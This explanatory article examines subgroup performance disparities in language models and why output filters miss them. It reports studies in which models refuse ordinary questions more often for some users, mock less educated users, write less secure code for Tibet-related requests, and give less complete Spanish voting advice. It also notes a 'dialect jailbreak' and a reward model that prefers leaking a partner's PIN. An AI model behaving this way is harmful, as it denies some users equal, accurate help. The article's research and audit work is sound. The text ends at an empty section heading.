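# Subgroup performance disparities in AI models that output filters cannot detect

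## What is a performance disparity, and what does an output filter check?

An AI model has a performance disparity when it does the same task better for some groups of people than for others. Its answers may be less often correct or less complete for one group, it may decline to answer that group more often, or it may write less secure code for them. Developers commonly pair a model with an output filter, a program that checks responses for harmful material. The filter checks one response at a time, but a disparity appears only across many responses, so a model can pass every check and still perform worse for one group.

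Suppose two developers ask a coding assistant for the same payment program, and one mentions that it is for a company in Tibet. Both get code that looks normal. Either program may contain a security flaw, since coding assistants make mistakes for everyone, so neither developer can tell from one program whether the assistant treats groups differently. Over thousands of such requests, however, the programs for Tibet have more flaws than the others.

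CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. The security company gave the model 50 coding tasks under 121 different descriptions of whom the code was for, and sent each prompt five times. A second language model then scored the code for vulnerabilities. With no description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% were vulnerable (68 of 250, about 20 more than expected at the baseline rate). CrowdStrike stresses that the code is less secure only "in the long-term average", and that the same prompt can also produce sound code.

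Tibet is a politically charged word for a Chinese model, and ordinary personal details seem to affect a model's code less. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,055 programming problems with either no description of the developer or one of 18 descriptions combining nationality, gender and experience. With a description, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on average 1.54 percentage points lower on correctness. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored higher with every description. Security flaws followed no systematic pattern in either model. An effect like the one in the opening case can therefore occur, but its size and direction depend on the model.

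### Subgroups, identity cues and gaps

A subgroup is a set of people who share a trait such as sex, race, dialect, age, schooling or country, or a combination of these. A language model can't observe the trait directly, but the text it receives may contain an identity cue, which is anything that suggests who is asking or who is described. A cue is explicit if the request states the trait, and implicit if a name, dialect or writing style suggests it.

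Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, illustrate the range of demographic cues with one medical question, in which a user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. In the explicit version, the model has a stored note that the user is a Black male. In one implicit version, the note gives only the name Tyrone. In another, the question is written in African American Vernacular English ("I done had unexplained weight loss"). In a third, the question follows a Black man's earlier conversation about converting a Cadillac to electric power.

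Different cues for the same group can have different effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports fewer refusals for prompts in dialect, and better treatment for users who sounded like members of a group than for users who said they belonged to it. Any description of a gap should therefore include the cue as well as the group.

The gap itself is a subtraction:

gap = P(error | group A) − P(error | group B)

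P(error | group A) is the probability that a response contains an error, given that the request comes from group A. If the model makes errors in 8% of its responses to group A and 5% of its responses to group B, the gap is 3 percentage points. An error can be any failure that testers can count, such as a wrong answer or a security flaw. Testers can also compare refusal rates, the share of requests from each group that the model declines to answer.

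An overall average hides the gap between groups. If the two groups are the same size, error rates of 8% for group A and 5% for group B average to 6.5%, the same as if both groups had 6.5%. The average hides more when the worse-served group is small. If group A makes up a tenth of users, the overall rate is 5.3%, close to the majority's 5%, and a developer who looks only at that number has little reason to investigate. The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each subgroup.

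Even separate figures can mislead if the subgroups are too broad. In the invented example below, all four combinations of sex and age are the same size:

| Error rate | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 8% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Men | 5% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Both sexes | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The error rate here is 3 percentage points higher for younger women and older men than for everyone else, even though there is no overall gap between women and men or between younger and older people.

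The definition also requires that the task be the same for both groups. Good medical advice sometimes depends on sex, so a model that ignored it would serve some patients badly. Tonneau and colleagues therefore use only questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender. For example, their salary questions state the job, location, education and experience, so there is no legitimate reason for the recommended figure to change.

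Whether a gap is a harm depends on the baseline used for comparison. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) acknowledges that the right baseline is hard to establish when the problem is a difference between groups. It focuses on the clearest cases, in which people end up worse off than they would have been with no AI system. That can happen when users wrongly trust a model to work equally well for everyone. By this standard, the group with 8% errors might still be better off with the model than without it. The gap would still exist, but people could reasonably disagree about how urgent it is.

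### How a language model is made, and why its responses vary

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In the second, developers train it on preferred responses. They usually start with examples of good answers to requests, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's judgments of which response is better.

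*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, gives a small example of what the second stage changes. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini "What is 44:4" under two user names. Before reinforcement learning, the response to Melissa was about a ratio of adults to infants, and the response to Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, both got the same correct division. The study warns against drawing conclusions from one or two responses.

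A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different response each time. A cue may shift the probabilities without determining any particular response. Eloundou and colleagues asked ChatGPT to "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. They varied only the stored name, Ashley or Anthony. With one name, the responses split almost evenly between the two meanings, while with the other name, 95% of the responses used the same meaning. When they replaced "5" with "some", the difference between the names disappeared.

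This randomness determines how many responses a tester needs. Suppose that the true error rates are 8% and 5%, and that the tester checks n independent responses for each group. The standard error of the measured gap, roughly the amount by which chance alone will typically move it, is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / n + 0.05 × 0.95 / n)

With 100 responses per group, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which is larger than the gap itself. With 1,000 it is 1.1 points, and with 10,000 it is 0.35. The Tibet figure also warrants some caution. If CrowdStrike's baseline also rests on 250 programs, the 8.2-point difference has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and it is one result among 121 descriptions. The better evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government, each led to significantly less secure code.

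### Offensive content, unequal service and unequal decisions

The word "bias" covers several problems that call for different tests. One is offensive content about a group, such as a response that insults immigrants. Another is unequal quality of service, where users get worse help because of who they are or seem to be. A third is unequal decisions about people described in a prompt, as when an employer uses a model to screen job applications and it passes over qualified women more often than qualified men. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) cites models that produce toxic speech at different rates when describing different groups, an example of the first problem, and models that perform worse on minority dialects, an example of the second. NIST likewise lists hateful content as one risk and "performance disparities between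 sub-groups or languages" under another.

Eloundou and colleagues use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness to the user in the conversation, and "third-person fairness" to mean fairness to people whom a system ranks or judges. One request can involve both. In their example, Lakisha asks a chatbot to help her write a reference letter for Emily. Lakisha has an interest in getting help as good as anyone else's, and Emily has an interest in the letter describing her fairly.

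Most research has examined the people being judged. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) argues that this work overlooks harm to users. In its example, two users ask for help negotiating a salary, and one gets assertive tactics while the other gets hedged suggestions. Nobody has ranked or rejected either user, so an audit of hiring or lending decisions would not detect the difference.

Zollo and colleagues warn that a model can perform equally well across groups on a standard test and still lead an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than white ones. They add that US discrimination law has established ways of dealing with decisions about jobs, loans and housing, but much of what a language model writes does not translate into a yes-or-no decision.

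Developers build output filters mainly to catch harmful content, including offensive content about groups. The subject here is unequal service and unequal decisions.

### What an output filter checks

An output filter checks one response, sometimes together with its prompt, and the result determines whether the response goes through. A current example is the free service described in OpenAI's *Moderation*. A developer can send it text or an image, or can request moderation while generating a response. In the second case, the service returns separate results for the user's input and the model's output.

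The filter checks the material against 13 categories of harm. These cover harassment, hate, advice on illegal acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with subdivisions such as threats and graphic detail. For each category, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the material belongs there. It also returns one overall flag. In OpenAI's worked example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the filter flags only the first.

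The developer's application then decides whether to show the response, withhold it or send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. Flags call for some caution because even a polite refusal can trigger one if it discusses something harmful.

Groups appear in the list of categories as targets of abuse. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines hate as content that expresses, incites or promotes hatred based on traits such as race, gender, religion or disability. It also describes training sentences of the form "[subject] is selfish", which count as hateful when the subject is "Latino" and as safe when it is "black blanket". None of the 13 categories covers an answer that is merely wrong, incomplete or insecure. They therefore don't cover the serious flaw in one of CrowdStrike's examples, where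 DeepSeek-R1 typed secret values directly into payment code it wrote for a financial institution in Tibet.

Other filters work similarly. NVIDIA describes Meta's Llama Guard 4 as a classifier that labels prompts and responses safe or unsafe and lists the categories that the unsafe ones violate. The newer models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) apply a policy that the developer writes instead of a fixed list. A developer could use such a policy to reject visibly careless code, which would remove some bad answers without showing who had been receiving them.

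Filters also misjudge the content they check. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three filters on web sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged. An earlier version of Llama Guard marked 38.1% of the sentences mentioning transgender people as unsafe, compared with 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The other two filters showed a difference in the same direction. If an application blocks whatever its filter flags, people who ask about transgender subjects may lose more legitimate answers than others do, which would make the service more unequal.

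An output filter normally keeps no record between requests. OpenAI lists the retention period for its moderation service as "None" for both abuse-monitoring logs and stored application data. Its main text-generation services keep abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, to enforce the company's usage policies. A call to the moderation service contains only the material the developer submits, with no count of how earlier users fared.

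## Do current models serve some groups worse than others?

In several tests, current models serve some groups worse than others. The measured gaps range from under one percentage point to more than 25, and they vary so much between models that one model's result is a poor guide to another's. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, report the widest gap in accuracy, which affects users who have little schooling and also come from outside the United States.

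### Schooling, English and country

The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B two sets of multiple-choice questions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that target common misconceptions, and SciQ supplied 1,000 science exam questions. They placed a short biography of the user before each question, and also asked every question without a biography as a control.

The right answer to a science question is the same for all of these users, whatever their biographies. Dr. Sharon Williams is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Jimmy, from small-town Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fixing old cars. Alexei comes from a Russian village with "not much school" and writes in broken English. Dr. Anika Patel has a PhD in astrophysics, but her English is also imperfect.

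On TruthfulQA, Claude, Llama and GPT-4 all scored significantly lower than the control for less educated users and for non-native speakers. The results on SciQ were weaker. Claude's accuracy fell clearly for less educated users, Llama's fell for less educated users who were also non-native speakers (at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1), and GPT-4's small decline was not significant.

Jimmy and Dr. Williams differ in much more than schooling, so the researchers also wrote closely matched biographies, with the same hobbies and very similar wording. The percentages of correct answers were:

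| Model and test | No biography | US, more schooling | US, less schooling | Iran, more schooling | Iran, less schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
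| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude's accuracy on science questions dropped by 26 points for the Iranian user with little schooling. It dropped by only 4 points for the American with little schooling and by less than 1 for the educated Iranian. Most of the drop comes from the combination of country and little schooling, so a tester who reported the two separately would have understated it.

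GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this experiment. Llama did much worse on science questions with any of these biographies, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, but the biographies raised its score on TruthfulQA. Its scores seem to depend more on whether a biography is present than on the user's schooling.

A further experiment compared countries, using biographies adapted from real PhD students' web pages. Claude again did worse for Iranians, with 92.9% on SciQ for the man and 91.3% for the woman, but it did better than the control for Chinese users on TruthfulQA (82.2% and 81.0%). The other two models showed essentially no difference by country. When the researchers rewrote the biographies to give these users little schooling, GPT-4 lost 2 to 3 points on SciQ, for Americans as much as for the others. The matched biographies produced no such loss, so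 GPT-4's small gap depends on the wording.

Claude's refusals followed the same pattern as its accuracy. It declined 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given and between 3.0% and 3.8% for the other types of user. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused less than 2% of questions from every group. Refusals count as missed questions on SciQ, so they explain part of Claude's lower accuracy there.

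In one case, Claude was asked which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. It correctly answered nuclear bombs when given no biography, but told the less educated Russian user that it was not comfortable discussing explosives and suggested fishing or folk music instead. The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those Claude gave to less educated users, some of it in imitation broken English. The figure for highly educated users was below 1%.

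Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these biographies are caricatures, and people rarely introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. However, a chatbot that stores facts about its users could supply similar details even if users don't type them. The study's age is a more serious limitation. Poole-Dayan and colleagues first posted it in June 2024, and although the AAAI conference proceedings published it in March 2026, all three models are now several generations old.

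### Stated and implied identity

Alexei says he comes from Russia, and he writes like someone who learned English late, so a model could be reacting to either cue. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías separated the two kinds of cue in tests of two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. They took 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked the models for a short completion of each.

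In three versions, the user introduced himself in standard English as a Black, White or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. The other three had no biography, and their instructions were written in African American Vernacular English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or, as the control, plain standard English. The experiment produced over 24,000 responses.

Qwen never refused, so the refusal results apply only to Gemma. In Haq and Saldías's statistical model, stating a Black identity raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a White one. Stating a Singaporean identity lowered it by 1.8 points. When the instruction was in dialect, the predicted refusal rate fell to nearly zero. They call this a "dialect jailbreak" and theorize that explicit words such as "Black" trigger safety training but dialect does not.

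Almost all of the refusals were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Out of roughly 2,200 requests per version, Gemma evaded 630 with the Black biography, 116 in African American English, 95 in plain English with no biography and 16 in Singlish. The White and Singaporean biographies account for the remaining 848 evasions. Only Singlish did better than the plain English control. African American English did slightly worse, so most of its improvement over the Black biography came from leaving out the biography.

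The safety explanation is also doubtful. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were explicit policy refusals, and the White biography received the most (15). The requests were sentence fragments, so replies asking for the rest of the prompt look more like failures to understand the request than safety measures. The user still gets no answer, which happened more than a quarter of the time with the Black biography.

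Responses to dialect were also less sanitised. When completing a sentence about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models gave self-described Black and Singaporean users vague phrases such as "legal trouble", but told users writing in dialect that he was convicted of corruption and served time in prison. Across all topics, the shift was slight. An automatic score of how negatively a text portrays its subject, from 0 to 1, moved by about 0.01 for the Black versions and 0.02 for the Singaporean ones, relative to the White versions. Many readers would consider the blunter answer better, so it is debatable which group this difference harms.

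Stating an identity gives a model different information from implying it through dialect. People don't usually begin a request by announcing their group, so the model may take the statement as a hint about what the user wants. Dialect only makes it more likely that the user belongs to a group, and it also signals informality. Users can often delete a stated identity, since it tends to come from a profile or stored memory, but few people can easily change how they write.

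Haq and Saldías drafted the dialect instructions with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic descriptions, but did not test real dialect speakers. They used a single template for each dialect (the African American one begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") and left the sentence to be completed in standard English. The results show how Gemma responds to a few conspicuous markers, which may differ from how it serves people who speak these dialects.

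Another test of imitated style gave results in the opposite direction. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) had a language model rewrite questions about people's incomes as if a White or Black man or woman were asking. A small model, OpenThinker2-7B, then predicted whether the person described earned more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 75% for the Black male style, 70% for both White styles and 60% for the Black female style.

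The rewriting itself could have caused this difference. In the example that Zhong and colleagues print, the "Black female" version begins "Hey girl", uses the word "edumacation", and ends with the rewriting model's apology for refusing the task. It also omits the person's age, education and working hours, which the White male version keeps, so a wrong prediction is unsurprising.

### Election questions in English and Spanish

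The language of a prompt is a cue to the user's identity, so researchers can use it to test for disparities without inventing a user biography. The best evidence on models from 2026 concerns language. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked each model 15 practical voting questions for each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, with web search on. They compared the responses with reference answers they had compiled from official sources.

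Overall, 71% of the English responses were accurate and complete, against 55% of the Spanish ones. Every model did worse in Spanish:

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 points |

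About 64% of the drop came from incomplete answers. Spanish speakers typically got the right basic rule, but the answer left out a deadline, an exception or part of the list of accepted documents. Such an answer looks fine, but a voter who follows it could miss a deadline or be turned away. Outdated or wrong answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. One of the wider gaps was on whether one can vote by mail, where 77% of English responses were complete, compared with only 42% of Spanish ones.

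The overall 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2 points with 900 responses in each language. The figures for single models are less certain because each is based on 150 responses per language. GPT-5.5's 7-point drop has a standard error of about 4 points, so its true gap could be close to zero. These rough calculations treat the responses as independent, although many answer the same question.

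The researchers submitted each question only once, and they chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where models are likely to make mistakes. They also reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps, so the overall error rates may not be typical. The comparison between languages is more reliable because these conditions applied equally to both. Seven analysts graded the responses, then re-examined a sample with the largest differences between English and Spanish grades, comparing the responses side by side.

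The gap nearly vanished when de la Fuente and colleagues gave the models a different task, answering leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for instance about voting by noncitizens. The models refuted 91% of these claims in English and 89% in Spanish. The researchers suggest that fact-checkers have covered such claims so thoroughly that the models have plenty of material to draw on. The gap between languages may be larger on other news topics. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Misinformation Monitor* that ten leading chatbots produced more false claims in Spanish, Russian and Chinese than in English.

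### Advice about money and eating disorders

Unlike questions about voting, many questions people ask chatbots have no right answer. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, had GPT-4o write financial advice for invented Indian users, keeping the request the same but varying the user's gender, caste, age, education, employment and place. The model also had to estimate each user's wealth, income and savings, both now and after following the advice, from profiles that contained no financial figures. It produced 31,734 responses in all.

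GPT-4o's assumed starting totals were 60.1% higher for men than for otherwise identical women, and its projected totals after the advice were 46.8% higher. The projections also differed by caste, averaging about 280,000 rupees for General-category users, who belong to none of India's officially disadvantaged groups, compared with about 209,000 for users from the Other Backward Classes and about 173,000 for those from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes.

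These gaps are in what the model assumes, and they cannot be scored as errors because the users do not exist. Mahajan compares the estimates with survey data and notes that Indian women do have less money than men on average, so a lower guess for a woman may be reasonable. But women get worse service if the model then bases its advice on that guess. Women more often got suggestions about cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy, while men got more about investing and starting businesses. In one pair of responses quoted in SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026), the model advised the man to start a monthly plan in a mutual fund and the woman to consider a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme. A woman with money to invest would get less useful advice than a man in the same position.

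If the model uses gender to fill in missing facts, supplying more facts should shrink the gap. Mahajan reports that it did, with a gap after advice of only 7.9% when the profile also named the user's district. However, this figure does not fit the averages in the paper's descriptive table, by which men's totals were still about 47% higher with the district included and 38% higher without it. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the effect of adding the district remains uncertain. GPT-4o is also an old model, from 2024.

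Other work on financial advice finds a much smaller difference. According to SmarterArticles, Richard Foltyn and Jonna Olsson compared 33 language models in 2026 and found an average gender gap of 1.8 percentage points in the share of savings that the models recommended putting into equities. A recommendation is closer to what a user would act on than a guess about the user's wealth.

Health advice can differ in safety as well as usefulness. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 real questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders to three recent open-weight models (Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6). They asked each model every question once alone and 16 times with a biography that varied race, gender and body mass index (BMI). Claude graded each response for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behaviour, giving 2 points for low risk, 1 for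 medium and 0 for high. The safety score is the percentage of the 14 possible points.

Users with a low BMI got much safer answers than users with a high BMI. The gap was about 15 points for Gemma and GLM and 25 for Qwen. A 15-point gap is about the same as two of the seven grades moving from low to medium risk. Women also got safer answers than men, and White users got safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally below 5 points, which is less than one step in one grade. The difference between Black and Asian users was not significant. Wang and colleagues think the models rely on a stereotype of eating disorders as an illness of thin White women.

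Part of the BMI gap may be justified, because losing more weight is a more immediate physical danger for someone who is already underweight, and a careful adviser might respond to that user with more alarm. But the questions came from a community where eating disorders are common, and heavier people can have them too. The race and gender gaps are smaller but have no such justification.

The grading adds some uncertainty. A clinician who graded a sample of the responses agreed with Claude on 74% of the labels. Where they disagreed, Claude more often rated the risk too low than too high. These errors could make all the models look safer than they are. They would distort the comparison between groups only if Claude were more lenient toward some biographies than others. The clinician's grades can't rule this out, because they cover only responses to questions without a biography.

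The three models refused only 0.04% of the time, so tracking refusals would have revealed almost nothing about the differences, which were in the advice itself. Mentioning an eating disorder in the biography raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points, which shows the models could give safer answers, but they did so less reliably for users who did not fit the expected profile.

### Tests that find little or nothing

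Merely stating a user's identity often changes a model's accuracy only slightly. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told models "I am" followed by one of 18 identities, covering education, religion, race, employment, age and gender. Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by at most 3.8 points between identities.

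The researchers also calculated how far each identity's score was from the average of all 18, then averaged those distances. The average distance was below 1 point for Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B on all four tests, which covered facts, general knowledge, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, it was 1.5 points or less on three of the tests but 4.5 points on the general-knowledge test.

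These figures are far below Claude 3 Opus's 26-point drop, possibly because Zhang and colleagues used newer models and had users state a single trait, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote whole life stories. Averaging over 18 identities can also hide poor results for one group. Education still affected factual accuracy the most, consistent with the earlier result.

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refused requests for career advice, or answered in a different tone, depending on the user's identity. They sent 30 requests to an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and to Llama 3.1-70B, each under eight identities that combined age, gender and whether the user was US-born or an immigrant. Neither model refused any of its 240 requests.

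This result is reassuring about career advice, where there is little reason to refuse anyone, but it does not rule out a modest gap on other topics, or even on this one. With 30 responses per identity, a group with a true refusal rate of 5% would show no refusals about one time in five.

The researchers did find differences in tone. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with young men than with older women born in the US. The difference was about a third of a word per 100 words, or one extra hedge in every two responses. For Llama, the clearest difference was a less positive tone toward older immigrant women than toward younger immigrant men.

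Even these small effects may be due to chance. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of identities on four measures of tone, or 112 comparisons per model. At the usual 5% threshold, five or six would look significant even if no real differences existed. The strongest hedging result has a p-value of 0.012, which is unremarkable among so many comparisons, and the researchers describe their findings as exploratory. They also counted words without judging the quality of the advice, so the audit does not show whether some users got better recommendations.

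In a much larger study, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI likewise found no significant difference in the quality of ChatGPT's responses when only the user's name changed.

### Size, direction and consistency

The studies suggest that the kind of cue matters more than whether one is present. A name or a one-line statement of identity usually changes accuracy by a few points at most. Gaps above 10 points appear when the whole request is in another language, when several disadvantages combine in one biography, or when the trait seems relevant to the question, as body size does to dieting. The task matters too. The same six models gave Spanish speakers less complete voting advice but refuted false claims about equally well in both languages.

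The disparities usually disadvantage people who already have less access to good information, such as Spanish speakers in the United States and people with little schooling. But this pattern has too many exceptions to be a general rule. Claude 3 Opus did better for educated Chinese users than when it had no information about the user, Gemma refused Singaporeans less often than White users, and Llama 3-8B answered fewer science questions correctly for an educated American than for a less educated one.

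All six models in the election study did worse in Spanish than in English, and all three in the eating-disorder study gave less safe answers to heavier users. Both studies tested models released in 2026, although some developers have since released newer ones. A strong model can still serve some groups worse than others. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked second in English but scored more than 20 points lower in Spanish.

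The evidence on schooling and country is older and less consistent. The large gap appeared in one of three models from 2024, and the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less, so the 26-point figure is not a reliable description of today's chatbots. It does show that a leading and widely used model at the time could answer a science question correctly for one person and refuse it or get it wrong for another because of a few sentences about where they lived and how much schooling they had.

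## How does a disparity become part of a model?

Most disparities seem unintentional. They often begin with the text that developers collect for pretraining. They can then widen or narrow through later steps such as training the model on preferred responses, compressing it to make it cheaper to run, and giving it information about the user.

### Scarce and unrepresentative text

A model learns a variety of English from examples, and its training data contains very few examples of some varieties. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) searched 12 open collections of pretraining text for African American Language, also known as African American Vernacular English. An automatic classifier found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, depending on the collection. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection limited to highly educational pages, the share was 0.0009%.

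The true shares may be even lower. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked documents that the classifier had picked out of C4, a widely used collection. They found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the documents, and the share was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. But the classifier counts a document only if the dialect is its most likely label, so it can miss a few lines of dialect in a longer page.

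Much of the remaining text poorly reflects how people speak. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with dialect features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents the classifier found in C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics, which differ from how someone would ask a chatbot about a lease or a rash.

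Developers also remove some African American Language when they clean the data. One version of C4 leaves out pages containing words on a block list. By Deas and colleagues' counts, the block list removes about 37% of the African American Language documents but only about 8% of all documents.

Many newer collections use trained filters instead of word lists. The researchers tested 16 such filters, designed to identify language or to judge toxicity or quality, on equal numbers of web pages in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. A preference for formal writing does not fully explain this, because two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia's formal prose as a model of good text.

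Better filters alone would not solve the shortage. Even without the block list, the classifier finds the dialect in only 0.11% of C4. Most of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than tweets or lyrics, but such transcripts are scarce online. Deas and colleagues therefore suspect that the choice of sources matters more than filtering. They could not examine the private training data used for most commercial chatbots, and they did not measure how the shortage affects a finished model's answers.

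### Why a lower average can mean a wider gap

Pretraining lowers the average error over all the text, and a small group has little effect on that average. Suppose that 95% of the examples come from group A and 5% from group B:

average error = 0.95 × (error for A) + 0.05 × (error for B)

At some point in training, the model makes errors on 5% of A's examples and 8% of B's, for an average of 5.15%. Suppose a change to the model would reduce A's error rate to 4% but raise B's to 20%. The average would fall to 4.8%, so training favours the change even though B's error rate more than doubles.

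The imbalance is far greater at the shares found in real collections. If a group supplies 0.18% of the examples, eliminating all its errors can lower the average error rate by at most 0.18 percentage points. A tiny improvement for everyone else would lower it more.

However, a large model can often learn both patterns, especially if the text makes clear which group is writing. Much of what it learns from mainstream English also helps it understand a dialect. The two patterns conflict most when the model has little spare capacity or cannot tell the groups apart.

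Rare material is also harder to learn because the model sees it less often. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.1-8B on factual questions about subjects of varying popularity. The model's accuracy was about 30 points higher on the most popular subjects than on the others. The study grouped questions rather than users, but people who ask about a small town or a little-documented tradition may well get worse answers for the same reason.

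### How preference training can widen or narrow a gap

The reward model that scores responses during training can have a disparity of its own. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model is correct when it gives the better response the higher score. The study then used automatic rules to translate the requests and responses into African American Language, and repeated the test.

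Accuracy fell for all 17 reward models, by 4 percentage points on average (from about 78% to 74%) and by as much as 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a request for a partner's iPhone PIN came with two responses, a refusal and the number "1234". The reward model scored the refusal higher when the request was in mainstream English, but scored "1234" higher when it read "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In another example, the request was the same in both versions and asked where to have a sick dog put down. A response offering sympathy and suggesting a vet scored higher in mainstream English, but a bare refusal scored higher in the dialect version.

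These scores matter because reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward the worse of two responses when the reward model ranks it higher. At 78% accuracy, 100 comparisons produce 78 pushes in the right direction and 22 in the wrong one, a net of 56. At 74%, the net is 48, one seventh less. This calculation assumes that every push is equally strong, which real training does not guarantee. Mire and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the effect on a finished product is unknown.

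All 17 reward models also gave lower scores to replies in African American Language than to mainstream versions of the same replies, even when the user had written in the dialect. Training on such scores would teach a chatbot to answer everyone in mainstream English. Some users may prefer that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

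The automatic translation weakens these tests because awkward sentences might deserve lower scores. When the researchers used pairs of texts written by people, nine reward models scored the dialect version significantly higher and six scored the mainstream version higher. But most of those texts were tweets, so the reward models had no request to judge them against. The loss of accuracy is therefore better evidence of unequal service than the lower scores for dialect, although it was also measured on translated text.

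Preference training can also reduce a disparity. Eloundou and colleagues compared four OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning, using 19 sets of requests. They used GPT-4o to judge how often the responses to male and female names differed in a way that reinforced a harmful stereotype. The rate fell in every set, by a factor of roughly 3 to 12. Other safety measures applied at the same stage may have contributed.

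The two results are compatible because they concern different faults. A rater comparing two responses can recognise a stereotype in one and choose the other, which provides a training signal. A slightly less complete answer for dialect speakers is harder to correct this way, because the rater sees two responses to the same request and not how the model would have answered someone else.

Training may also remove a bias only where it is easy to recognise. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes work by Hofmann and colleagues on models trained with human feedback. The models described African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned them explicitly, but still judged speakers negatively when only their dialect suggested their race.

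### Compression after training

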